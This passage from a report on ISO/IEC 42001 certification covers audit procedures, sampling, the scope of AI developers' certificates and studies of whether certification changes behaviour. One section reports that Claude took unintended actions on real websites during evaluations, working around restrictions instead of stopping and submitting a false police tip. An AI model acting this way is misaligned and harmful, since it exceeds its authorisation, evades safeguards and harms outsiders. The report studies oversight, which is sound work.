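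| Result (Measure 2.6) | None in 30, so the risk is within tolerance. | None in 3,000, so the risk is within tolerance. |
| Residual risk that a manager accepts (6.1.3) | Wrong payments are unlikely. | The rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. |
| Decision (Manage 1.1) | Proceed | Proceed |

Alder's definition of "unlikely" is circular because it refers back to the test. Alder still has a criterion, a plan, a result, an approval and a decision, so it can fill in every row as completely as Birch can.

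A rule of "no failures in testing" also favours smaller tests, so a developer under pressure to launch could improve its chances of approval by running fewer trials. An agent that pays the wrong account 1% of the time has a 74% chance of passing Alder's test and practically no chance of passing Birch's. If Birch had seen one wrong payment in its 3,000 trials, it would have failed its own requirement while Alder passed, even though Birch's upper bound would have been about 0.16%, far below Alder's 9.5%.

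Birch's figure depends on the trials being independent and resembling real work. If Birch had run the same 30 invoices 100 times each, the agent might have behaved almost identically on every repeat of an invoice, and the evidence would be closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. A record that gives only the total number of trials would not show this repetition.

### How far can an auditor challenge the criterion?

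Alder's file might fail a good audit, because an auditor who knows some statistics could cite three provisions of ISO/IEC 42001 against it. Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" and, where applicable, an assessment of the "realistic likelihood" of each risk. Clause 9.1 requires the developer to determine measurement methods that ensure valid results, as applicable.

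Alder's 30-invoice test may not give consistent results. An agent that pays the wrong account 2.3% of the time will pass about half the time, so two teams assessing the same agent could easily reach opposite verdicts. Birch's test is just as uncertain for an agent that fails about 0.02% of the time, but a wrong verdict there means rejecting an agent that is within Birch's limit. At Alder, the uncertain range includes failure rates that most customers would find alarming. The auditor could also object that "unlikely" isn't a realistic likelihood if it covers anything from zero to 9.5%, or that a requirement based on it isn't "appropriate" under A.6.2.5.

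The challenge is strongest when the developer has stated a limit that its evidence can't support. If Alder had adopted Birch's limit of 0.1% and still run only 30 trials, it couldn't have shown that it met the limit, because bringing the upper bound below 0.1% takes 2,995 independent trials with no failures. An auditor could reach that conclusion without deciding what rate is safe.

Alder can also fix the mismatch by changing the limit. If it replaces "unlikely" with "no more than 10% of invoices", thirty error-free trials support the claim, since the 9.5% upper bound is below 10%, and Alder can use the same measure every year. The auditor can still ask how the impact assessment treats 100 wrong payments a day, whether the manager knew that figure when accepting the risk, and whether customers' contracts allow it. These questions might embarrass Alder into lowering the limit. But if Alder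 has documented answers and breaks no law or contract, clause 6.1.2 does not rule out a 10% limit.

Comparability doesn't help here either, because the clause concerns repeated assessments by one organisation and doesn't require Alder's criterion to be comparable with Birch's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem how developers of the most capable models can make their criteria for accepting risk consistent enough for outsiders to compare.

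The challenge also requires an auditor who looks at this test and understands it. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001, addresses auditors' AI-specific competence (ISO/IEC, 2025). However, auditors work from samples and may never open the file on Alder's payment agent.

The NIST framework has no auditor to raise the matter. A customer could make a similar argument from Measure 2.6, since 30 trials hardly demonstrate that a payment agent is safe, but the customer would first have to learn that Alder ran only 30.

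## How do auditors decide whether to certify an AI management system?

Whether an auditor opens the file on Alder's 30 invoices depends on how certification bodies plan their audits. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets rules for certifying every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI management systems. Auditors who follow these standards examine a sample of a developer's records, interview its staff and check whether it follows ISO/IEC 42001 and its own procedures. Neither standard requires them to test the AI system.

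### Who checks whom

The developer runs the management system, the certification body audits it, and the accreditation body assesses the certification body. The developer pays the certification body's fees, so ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certification body to identify and document threats to its impartiality, and to turn down a client if a relationship poses an unacceptable threat.

NABCB, an Indian accreditation body, uses the form *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) when it assesses certification bodies for accreditation. The form reproduces most of the clauses of both standards. Next to each clause, the certification body names its document that addresses the requirement, and NABCB's assessors mark "yes" or "no" and add comments.

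The form is also useful to outsiders, because ISO and IEC sell the standard. The free sample of ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) contains little more than the contents list and foreword. JSA's *ＡＩマネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項*, a Japanese draft with the same technical content, includes the annexes on audit time.

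### Who may audit

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have university-level education or equivalent training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing other management systems.

An audit team leader must have learned the job under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition period of up to two years after 2025, information security audits can count instead, presumably because few people had that experience when the standard came out.

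The team as a whole must know all the Annex A controls, the laws that apply to AI, impact assessment, data quality, bias and machine learning methods. It must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system. The auditors need to know about monitoring and measurement, but the requirements don't explicitly include statistics, so an auditor who meets them all might still miss what is wrong with a test on 30 invoices.

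To avoid conflicts of interest, a certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them inspections. It may teach public courses if they contain only generic information.

During an audit, an auditor may point out an opportunity for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution. For example, if she thinks the insurer's release test is too small, she can say that it could be improved, but she can't design a better one for the insurer.

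### Scope and audit time

A developer applies with details of its sites, processes, outsourced work and legal obligations, and the names of any consultants who helped it. The certification body reviews the application and decides whether it is competent to do the audit. If it declines the application, it must explain why.

The certification body must also ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the developer has assessed the risks of services partly outside the scope. If the insurer includes its claims assistant but ignores the supplier's model it runs on, the auditors should object. The insurer could still seek certification for its fraud detector alone, as long as the certificate does not describe the scope in a misleading way.

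The length of the audit depends first on how many people under the developer's control take part in the AI life cycle. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from an accounting firm, advises companies to count third-party vendors too, but JSA's draft excludes external service providers. Under the draft, the insurer would count its own staff and contract workers but not its model supplier's engineers.

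One of the standard's worked examples is a company that produces a single AI system for cars. The company has 125 people involved in the AI life cycle, operates under two sets of regulations and has added two controls of its own to those in Annex A.

| Item | Auditor days |
|---|---|
| Base time for an AI producer with 86 to 125 people | 12.0 |
| One set of regulations beyond the first | 1.0 |
| Two additional controls, at 0.1 each | 0.2 |
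| Total for the initial audit | 13.2 |

A company of the same size that only uses AI would start from 8 days, and one with several roles from 16.

The standard also offers a second method, which scores the client's business and AI systems and adjusts the base audit time by a percentage. In the standard's example, a similar company, also with 125 people, gets an increase of 10% to 50%, for a total of 13.2 to 18 days. NSAI, an Irish certification body, uses percentages of this kind. Two certifiers could therefore follow the standard and arrive at audit times several days apart for much the same client.

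The total also includes planning and report-writing, though on-site work should normally take up at least 70% of it. For the car company, 70% is about nine days, in which the auditors have to cover clauses 4 to 10 and 40 controls. They are unlikely to spend more than a few hours on a single release.

### Stage 1: documents and readiness

In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system. They collect the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, including the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and check whether the developer is ready for a full audit. At the certification body LRQA, the visit usually lasts two days and includes a review with top management, according to its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*.

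The auditors write a report that identifies any concerns they could classify as nonconformities in stage 2. For example, they might notice that the insurer has no process for repeating its impact assessments. The standards set no interval between the stages, but the certification body has to consider how long the client needs to resolve such concerns. It can postpone or cancel stage 2 if the problems are serious.

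Before stage 1 begins, the developer must tell the certification body which information it considers too confidential to show. ISO/IEC 42006 gives source code, raw data and records about the effectiveness of controls as examples. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that information. If it can't, the audit can't go ahead until the developer grants access.

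### Stage 2: interviews, records and samples

In Stage 2, auditors examine how the management system works in practice. They must at least conduct interviews, observe work in progress, and review documents and records. They can do some of this remotely if the certification body has analysed the risks of doing so.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors also use stage 2 to check whether the developer follows its own policies and procedures and keeps to its objectives. If the insurer's procedure requires a test on 2,000 past claims before each release, and staff tested only 500, the auditors can report a nonconformity even though ISO/IEC 42001 itself doesn't require 2,000.

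This gives developers a reason to write undemanding procedures. It is much harder to show that an insurer broke its procedure if the procedure requires "suitable testing" than if it requires testing on 2,000 claims. Two other audit objectives in ISO/IEC 42006 counter this incentive. Auditors must determine whether the management system is effective, and ensure that the developer has identified the controls that its risk assessment shows to be necessary. But they judge effectiveness largely by the developer's own objectives.

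Auditors rely on samples throughout. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires "appropriate sampling" but doesn't specify how many records to check. At the closing meeting, the lead auditor must remind the client that the evidence came from a sample and is therefore uncertain. The written report must include a disclaimer saying the same.

### Nonconformities and the decision

For each nonconformity, the auditors cite a specific requirement and describe the evidence in detail. They must not suggest the cause or the remedy, or record a nonconformity as an opportunity for improvement.

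ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls a nonconformity major if it affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. Several minor nonconformities about the same issue can add up to a major one if they point to a systemic failure. The distinction leaves room for judgment, but the consequences differ:

- For a major nonconformity, the certification body must verify that the developer has corrected the problem and dealt with its cause before it grants a certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.
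- For a minor one, it only has to accept the developer's plan for doing so. A newly certified developer may therefore still have faults to correct.

Auditors recommend whether to grant the certificate, but people who did not carry out the audit must make the decision. These decision-makers work mainly from the audit report, so they can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence but are unlikely to notice if the auditors failed to request a record. The person who makes the final decision doesn't need work experience with AI, as long as someone else with that experience reviewed the report.

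A developer that disagrees with the outcome can appeal, and the certification body must assign the appeal to people who took no part in the audit or the decision.

### The certificate and the next three years

The certificate lists the developer's name, the scope, the dates and the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used. A customer who obtains the statement can therefore check that it is the same version.

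ISO/IEC 42006 also requires a sentence stating that the certificate does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The insurer could advertise that its AI management system is certified, but it may not put the certification mark on its assistant or imply that the assistant is certified.

A certificate lasts for up to three years. The table shows when the audits take place, with approximate times for the car company if nothing about it changes.

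| Audit | When | Auditor days |
|---|---|---|
| Initial audit, stages 1 and 2 | Before the certification decision | 13.2 |
| First surveillance audit | Within 12 months of the decision | 4.4 |
| Second surveillance audit | In the second year | 4.4 |
| Recertification audit | In the third year, before the certificate expires | At least 8.8 |

Surveillance audits needn't cover the whole management system, but each one must examine the developer's internal audits, management review, complaints, changes and response to earlier nonconformities. If the lead auditor's conclusion is positive, the certificate stays in force without a separate decision by other people. Recertification covers every requirement again and considers how the system performed over the whole certification cycle.

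A developer that updates its AI system every week will make about 50 releases between surveillance audits. It must tell the certification body without delay about matters that could affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, the departure of key staff and major changes to processes. They don't include a new version of a product, and a developer that follows its usual process for an update probably has nothing to report.

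ISO/IEC 42006 partly closes this gap for AI systems that are high-risk or serve sensitive purposes, such as health. For these systems, the certification body must agree with the client on additional surveillance. They can choose their own indicators of changes relevant to the certification, and if an indicator changes, the certification body must assess whether it needs to take further action. For example, the insurer and its certifier might agree on a report whenever the rate of wrongful refusals doubles.

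Complaints can also lead to an audit. Anyone can complain about a certified developer to the certification body, which must then consider whether the management system is working. The body can audit the developer at short notice or unannounced. If it finds a serious or persistent failure, it must suspend the certificate, usually for no more than six months, and then withdraw it or narrow its scope if the developer hasn't resolved the problem.

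### An auditor samples version 3.2

Suppose the insurer released 24 updates to its claims assistant in the year before its stage 2 audit. The auditor asks for the full list and picks version 3.2 herself, because it was the first to use a new model from the supplier. She then asks for these records:

| Record | What she wants to find out |
|---|---|
| The statement of applicability in force at the time | Had the insurer selected the controls on testing and deployment? |
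| The deployment plan and release requirements | What did version 3.2 have to achieve before it went live? |
| The test plan and dated results | Did staff run the planned tests on this version, and before the release? |
| The risk and impact assessments | Did the insurer consider the change of model? |
| The approval of residual risks | Did the designated manager accept the risks, and on what information? |
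| Event logs, weekly error counts and complaints | Did the assistant perform as expected once customers used it? |

Some of these may not be separate documents. Companies that build their own language models often record the stages of development in issue-tracking software, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. If the insurer does the same, a ticket with a test result, a date and a manager's approval could serve as evidence.

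The auditor also talks to the claims handler who checked the test answers and to the manager who approved the release. She sits beside an employee whose job is to read unfavourable answers before they go out, and may see him click through some without reading them. But he knows she is watching, so he may be more careful than usual.

Here is how she would probably classify various findings, assuming that the insurer selected both controls:

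| Finding | Nonconformity? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3.2 had no deployment plan. | Yes | The deployment control requires one. |
| The error rate was 0.3%, the limit was 0.1%, and nobody approved an exception. | Yes | The insurer released a version that did not meet its own requirement. |
| The error rate was 0.3%, and a manager approved an exception under a written procedure. | Probably not | The insurer followed its rules, if they allow such exceptions. |
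| Nobody has checked how many errors the employees miss. | Yes | The insurer must verify that its risk treatment is effective. |
| The limit is 1%, and every release has met it. | No | No requirement sets a stricter limit. |

The missing plan would probably be a minor nonconformity if the other releases she looks at have one. If none of them does, the insurer doesn't really have a process for planning deployments, and she could well call it major. The missed limit is more serious even if it happened only once, because release requirements are meant to keep such versions away from customers. She would want to know whether the engineer overlooked the result or saw it and went ahead anyway.

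The auditor may think a 1% limit is far too high, but if the insurer can answer her questions about it, there is no requirement she can cite against it. The same is true of Alder's 10% limit.

Her sample may also miss the worst release. Suppose staff skipped the test for two of the 24 updates. If the auditor picks three updates at random, the probability that at least one of the two is among them is:

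1 − (22/24 × 21/23 × 20/22) ≈ 24%

The auditor would have to check seven releases to have an even chance of finding a missing test. Picking the riskiest ones, as she did with version 3.2, may improve her odds, because engineers in a hurry to launch a new model have more reason to skip a test. It could also lower them if staff take more care with big changes than with small ones. Comparing the dates of all 24 releases with the dates of the test reports would be quicker, and would reveal a missing test without her reading any of the results.

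### Do auditors test the AI system?

ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 neither require nor forbid auditors to test a model, repeat the developer's tests or recalculate the model's error rates. Interviews, observation and document review are only the minimum, so an auditor could watch the insurer's staff run a test or put questions to the assistant herself.

Even a few questions could be informative. If the assistant wrongly denied cover in one of 20 answers, the auditor would have good reason to go back to the test results and weekly error counts, because an assistant that kept to the insurer's limit of 0.1% would make a mistake in 20 answers only about 2% of the time. The error alone would not be a nonconformity, since the limit allows some errors.

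If auditors find an immediate and significant risk, such as a danger to safety, the lead auditor must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certification body. They can then change the audit plan or end the audit. Auditors cannot stop a release or take an AI system out of use, but the certification body can refuse or suspend the certificate.

Product certification would be a more direct way to examine the AI system itself. Product certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17065. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 explains that a product scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which ISO/IEC intended as a way to avoid duplicate testing. Before ISO/IEC 42001 came out, the Standards Council of Canada, an accreditation body, piloted both kinds of assessment. One part of the pilot assessed an organisation's management system, and the other reviewed AI products and services, to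 find out how the management system's controls connected to the evidence from the product and service reviews.

### How accreditation bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42006

Accreditation bodies began work on AI before ISO/IEC 42006 was ready. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes how the Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certification body, MHM Advisory, using the draft. After ISO and IEC published the final text, the council began moving MHM Advisory to that edition, and it now assesses new applicants against it.

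The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) also ran a pilot. By July 2024 it had six applications from certification bodies and was still working out what its assessors needed to know, according to BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024). It set up a technical committee to define, in its words, "what good looks like" in this kind of certification. It gave its first accreditation to BSI's certification business, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). The pilot is now over, and UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* lists ISO/IEC 42006 alongside ISO/IEC 17021-1 as a basis for accreditation.

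In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) includes ISO/IEC 42006 and a rule of its own among its requirements. The certifiers it accredited in early 2026 include DQS (2026) and BSI (2026). Japan adopted ISO/IEC 42006 unchanged on 20 August 2026 as JSA's *AI マネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項* (2026). In Europe, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) was open for public comment until 10 October.

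The Canadian pilot gives some idea of where developers and auditors have difficulty. According to Sartoretto, a communications adviser at the Standards Council, it showed the need for inventories of AI systems, records of where data came from, management of the risks of other companies' models, and disciplined change management. These general lessons don't include counts of nonconformities, so they don't show how often auditors find each problem. Several bear directly on releases. An auditor needs an inventory to be sure that she is choosing from all the developer's systems, and without good change management she may not be able to tell which version a test result belongs to.

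The council also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general". For higher-risk uses, the council recommends combining the standard with a sector-specific scheme that adds testable criteria and sampling rules, as certifiers already do in forestry and food safety. A scheme for insurers could set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals and specify how many releases an auditor must examine. The auditor in the example could then report a 1% limit as a nonconformity if the scheme's maximum were lower.

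## What do the certificates held by AI developers cover?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but for different parts of their AI work. One of Microsoft's certifications covers two office assistants, while OpenAI's management system covers its consumer and business models in general. A certificate applies only to the work within its scope, so if the supplier of the insurer's language model is certified, the insurer still needs to check whether the scope includes that model.

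### Products, services and models

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, named four services when it announced its certificate in November 2024. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* refers customers to the certificate for the list of covered services. One of the four, Bedrock, lets customers use language models from several companies. The certificate presumably covers how AWS chooses and offers those models, but not how the other companies trained them.

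*Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced Google's certification a month later. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the Gemini app as a certified product but doesn't mention the training of the models it uses.

Microsoft seeks certification product by product. Its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and Microsoft (2025) announced a separate certification for a catalogue of AI models and an assistant for security staff. By 2026 the list had grown to eight products, including the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*, an article on a Polish technology site. Oracle has several management systems, including one for its cloud AI services and another for health services. The certification IBM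 announced covers its Granite family of models.

The table compares the five companies' public descriptions of what their certificates cover. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* has one of the broadest descriptions, while Anthropic's announcement (2025) refers only to "our AI management system".

| Company | What the certification covers | Certifier (accreditation body) | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Schellman (ANAB) | Announced November 2024, surveillance audit November 2025 |
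| Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Not named | Announced 18 December 2024 |
| Anthropic | Its AI management system, with no further detail | Schellman (ANAB) | Announced 13 January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Mastermind (IAS) | Certified March 2025, audited again March 2026 |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Mastermind (IAS) | Announced 17 July 2025 |
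| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models | Not named | Not given |

IAS, the International Accreditation Service, is a US accreditation body like ANAB. Google refers customers to IAF CertSearch, a database of accredited certificates, for a copy of its certificate. Schellman also audited IBM and Oracle, so one firm's view of adequate evidence may affect much of the industry.

Two of these companies have reported clean follow-up audits. AWS had no findings in November 2025. Microsoft 365 Copilot's 2026 audit produced no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. The article calls this a recertification, but an audit one year into the three-year cycle would normally be a surveillance audit, which can be narrower. A clean result means the auditors found no unmet requirement in the records they sampled,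 but it doesn't show how often Copilot makes mistakes.

### Two scope statements

Under OpenAI's one-sentence scope statement, the management system covers the company's "consumer and business AI products and models" in the roles of AI producer and AI provider. Under ISO/IEC 22989, an AI producer designs, develops, tests and deploys AI products. The scope therefore probably includes training models, though the statement doesn't mention training.

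It is less clear whether the scope includes models that OpenAI hasn't released. If "consumer and business" describes the models as well as the products, the scope may exclude a model that only OpenAI's own researchers use. The sentence also leaves out the role of AI user. If an employee gives an unreleased model access to company files for a work task, OpenAI might regard that as part of producing the model or as use outside the scope.

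OpenAI says it "maintains" certifications for information security and privacy, but for AI it says it "maintains" a management system, which a company can do without a certificate. It explicitly claims AI certification only in a badge further down the page, labelled "ISO 42001 Certified". OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a matrix dated 28 July, has columns for the security and privacy standards but none for ISO/IEC 42001. Customers therefore can't use it to check whether the AI certificate covers a particular product, such as the programming assistant Codex.

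Automation Anywhere, a US company whose software automates office work, has published its whole certificate. The *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued by the certifier A-LIGN, is valid from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028. Its scope covers all AI-based products the company delivers to customers, including AI agents. It also lists a single location, in San Jose, California, and the departments whose staff design, develop, test and deploy the products.

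The scope of Automation Anywhere's certificate covers the company's own models and outside large language models that it accesses through services such as Bedrock. For its own models, "developed" presumably includes training. The company had no part in training the outside models, so it can manage only how it selects and uses them.

The products in scope run in cloud environments that Automation Anywhere manages, so a copy on a customer's own servers would seem to fall outside the scope. An AI tool that the company used only to screen its own job applicants would also seem to fall outside, because the company wouldn't deliver it to customers. The certificate lists "AI User" as one of the company's roles, but this may refer to its use of other companies' models.

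### The missing statement of applicability

A-LIGN's certificate cites version 1.2 of the statement of applicability, dated 4 June 2025, but doesn't include it. Under a clause of ISO/IEC 42006 that NABCB reproduces, this statement "defines the scope of certification". Without it, a customer can see which products are in scope but can't tell whether the developer excluded the controls on testing and deployment.

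The large developers publish little more. Microsoft makes its certificate and audit report available through an online portal, which is more than most do. Anthropic promises the certificate and an overview of the standard on its Trust Center, but its announcement doesn't mention the statement of applicability (SoA). OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers a document called "ISO SoA" without naming which standard it covers. The accompanying text mentions only security and privacy standards, so the document probably isn't about AI.

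A customer can get some of this information from the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid, which standard it is for and what its scope is. In exceptional cases, such as for security reasons, a client can have some details withheld. The insurer could therefore obtain a supplier's scope statement even if the supplier's website only displayed a badge, but it would have to ask the supplier for the statement of applicability.

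### What a certificate attests

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that an organisation has documented how it finds and deals with AI risks, and that auditors have examined this. They don't treat it as evidence that any of the organisation's systems is "safe, lawful or fair". They add that the same point appears in ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certification bodies, which is roughly right. The disclaimer about product labels that the standard requires on certificates doesn't mention safety or fairness, but auditors needn't test an AI system, so they can hardly vouch for either.

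ISO/IEC 17021-1 is more explicit about lawfulness. Auditors determine whether the management system can ensure that the client meets its legal obligations, but a note adds that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The insurer's auditors might confirm that somebody tracks changes in insurance law without checking whether the assistant's refusals comply with that law.

ISO/IEC 42006 makes a similar distinction in its rules on liability. It requires certification bodies to have insurance or an equivalent arrangement. According to a note in the standard, this covers damage resulting from a client's failure to conform to ISO/IEC 42001 during certification, not product liability. Certifiers also limit what they promise for other standards. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* for Google's quality-management system disclaims any assurance about the certified organisation's performance,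 citing the limits of sample-based audits.

Announcements can blur this distinction. An IBM vice-president called Granite the first open model family "to meet that bar", which a reader could easily take to mean that the models had passed a test. If a client makes misleading statements about its certificate, the certification body must act, for example by requesting a correction or by suspending or withdrawing the certificate.

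Darapaneni and colleagues argue that a certificate can still help to show due care in a negligence case. In their example, a certified company's medical AI system can book a follow-up test for a patient by itself. The certificate satisfies a distributor that wants to see mature governance, but a court can't use it to determine whether the system should have booked that test.

A supplier's certificate also does not cover its customers. Microsoft says customers can use Copilot's certification in their own compliance assessment, but they need an assessor to examine their controls and how they have set Copilot up. Likewise, the insurer can cite its supplier's certificate when it assesses the underlying model, but it still has to assess the risk that its assistant will misread a policy.

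### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that the company's AI model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

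Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate was very probably in force at the time. Anthropic announced it in January 2025, and a certificate can last three years if the company passes its surveillance audits. In July 2026 an Anthropic help page still listed the standard among the company's credentials. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) dates from 21 October 2025 and was still in the public register about a year later. None of these pages gives an expiry date.

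It is less certain whether the certificate covered the evaluations and internal use. The announcement refers to policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems, and to "rigorous testing", which suggests that evaluations are included. The help page gives a narrower description, about commercial products such as Claude for Work. Evaluations could still be in scope under that description, because testing a model before selling it is part of developing a commercial product. Employees' everyday use of Claude fits it less well. The scope statement on the certificate might resolve this, and the statement of applicability would show which controls Anthropic had selected.

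If the evaluations were in scope, Anthropic had to consider how they could affect outsiders, because the impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 covers the consequences of developing a system as well as using it. This is particularly relevant to tests with live internet access, which may be meant to inform a release decision but can affect a police force before anyone has made it. The control that requires a system to meet its requirements "prior to deployment" may not apply at that point if the developer doesn't count an evaluation as deployment.

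The incidents would not in themselves be nonconformities, because Anthropic might have assessed and accepted the risk of such actions and followed its own procedures throughout. If it skipped an assessment that its procedures required, that would be a nonconformity even if no website had been affected. The published incidents are compatible with either case. At the next surveillance audit, Schellman's auditors could ask to see the assessment and ask what Anthropic did after discovering the problem. Suspending internet access deals with the immediate fault, but if there was a nonconformity, clause 10 would also require Anthropic to look for its cause.

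If the certificate's scope did not include these activities, the certificate had no bearing on them. Even if the scope did include them, the incidents don't show that Schellman was wrong to grant the certificate, because the initial audit took place before January 2025 and Anthropic didn't release Claude Haiku 4.5 until October 2025. There is also no evidence that certification led Anthropic to find or disclose the incidents, since a developer without a certificate could have done both.

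## Does certification change what organisations do?

There seems to be no controlled study of whether ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework changes how developers build, test or release AI systems. Researchers have studied certification and auditing for much longer in other fields, mainly quality and environmental management. Certified organisations in those fields often do better than uncertified ones, but some change very little. An experiment in India found that auditors reported more honestly when the companies they audited didn't choose or pay them.

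### Early reports on ISO/IEC 42001

*CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way to score AI risks, cites two studies that report benefits from adopting ISO/IEC 42001, one in logistics (Mazzinghy and colleagues, 2025) and one in clinical settings (Ranjbar and colleagues, 2024). The benefits included greater resilience, a better reputation and more customer trust. ISO and IEC published the standard only in December 2023, so the 2024 study can cover about a year of use at most. Reputation and trust are also weak evidence about releases. The insurer's customers might trust its claims assistant more after seeing a certificate, even if they get as many wrong refusals as before.

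*TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK adopted ISO/IEC 42001 while deploying an assistant based on large language models. The company already had management systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and environmental management. It mapped the standard's requirements onto these systems and aligned its security processes with them. Its AI management system also includes measures of AI use, internal audits and regular feedback interviews with users. Some of this activity is probably new, but a company with five management systems is already used to audits and records. Its experience therefore provides little evidence of what the standard would change at a start-up that has none.

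### Were the certified firms better to begin with?

Suppose insurers with a certificate make half as many wrong refusals as insurers without one. Certification might have halved their errors, or the insurers that applied might already have been more careful and made fewer errors. Researchers comparing certified and uncertified firms have to account for this second explanation, called selection.

ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems, is a useful precedent because it requires policies, objectives and audits but sets no emission limits. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) describes its monitoring and sanctions as weak. The study compared more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution, and found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. It took account of each facility's earlier emissions and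 compliance record, and allowed for the possibility that environmental performance influences the decision to certify. Another study by Potoski and Prakash, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, covered about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 also improved compliance with government regulations.

Such adjustments work only if the researchers know enough about why facilities certify. If a new plant manager applies for a certificate and also replaces leaking valves, and nothing in the data reflects her arrival, the researchers may attribute the effects of her repairs to the certificate.

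Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied the quality standard ISO 9001 in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. To address selection bias, they used each company's characteristics to estimate its probability of adopting the standard, then compared adopters with similar non-adopters. Only about 0.6% of the companies adopted the standard in a given year, so there were many non-adopters to choose from. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Those that survived also grew faster in sales and employment, but their total injury costs did not fall.

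Matching removes only the differences that researchers can observe, so the new manager would be a problem here too. The choice of outcome also matters. Survival and growth benefit the company, but the harms at issue in an AI release, like injuries, fall mostly on other people.

Potoski and Prakash (2014) found in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* that the effect of ISO 14001 on pollution also depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. This could explain why studies of the standard have disagreed, and it is a reason not to assume that results from US facilities hold elsewhere.

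### Certificates without much change

An average can also hide large differences among certified firms. In other research on ISO 14001, certified facilities as a whole did not perform significantly better environmentally than uncertified ones. Those that had implemented the standard thoroughly did perform better, but those that had implemented it poorly did not. Management researchers call this gap between certification and practice decoupling. A firm that wants a certificate mainly for respectability may do enough to pass the audit but too little to reduce its pollution.

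Selection could also explain part of this result, since a well-run facility may be good at both implementing standards and controlling pollution. But the result still matters to customers, because all these facilities hold the same certificate. If the certificate doesn't distinguish thorough firms from the rest, customers need other evidence to do so.

Boiral (2007) studied nine organisations certified to ISO 14001 and found a gap between what managers said about the standard and what people did. The organisations adapted the standard to their own objectives and constraints, so their practices differed even though they had all been under pressure to adopt it. Nine cases are too few to estimate how common such gaps are. The insurer would have one if its managers sincerely praised the human review of answers while employees approved the answers without checking them.

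### Who pays the auditor?

Auditors are supposed to notice such gaps, but the company they audit usually chooses and pays them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether this arrangement affects what auditors report. They ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, where plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit.

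The existing system had rules against dishonest auditing. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, but in practice there was little oversight. Plants in the control group paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. At most plants, this was less than the cost of taking the required samples, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

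The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system:

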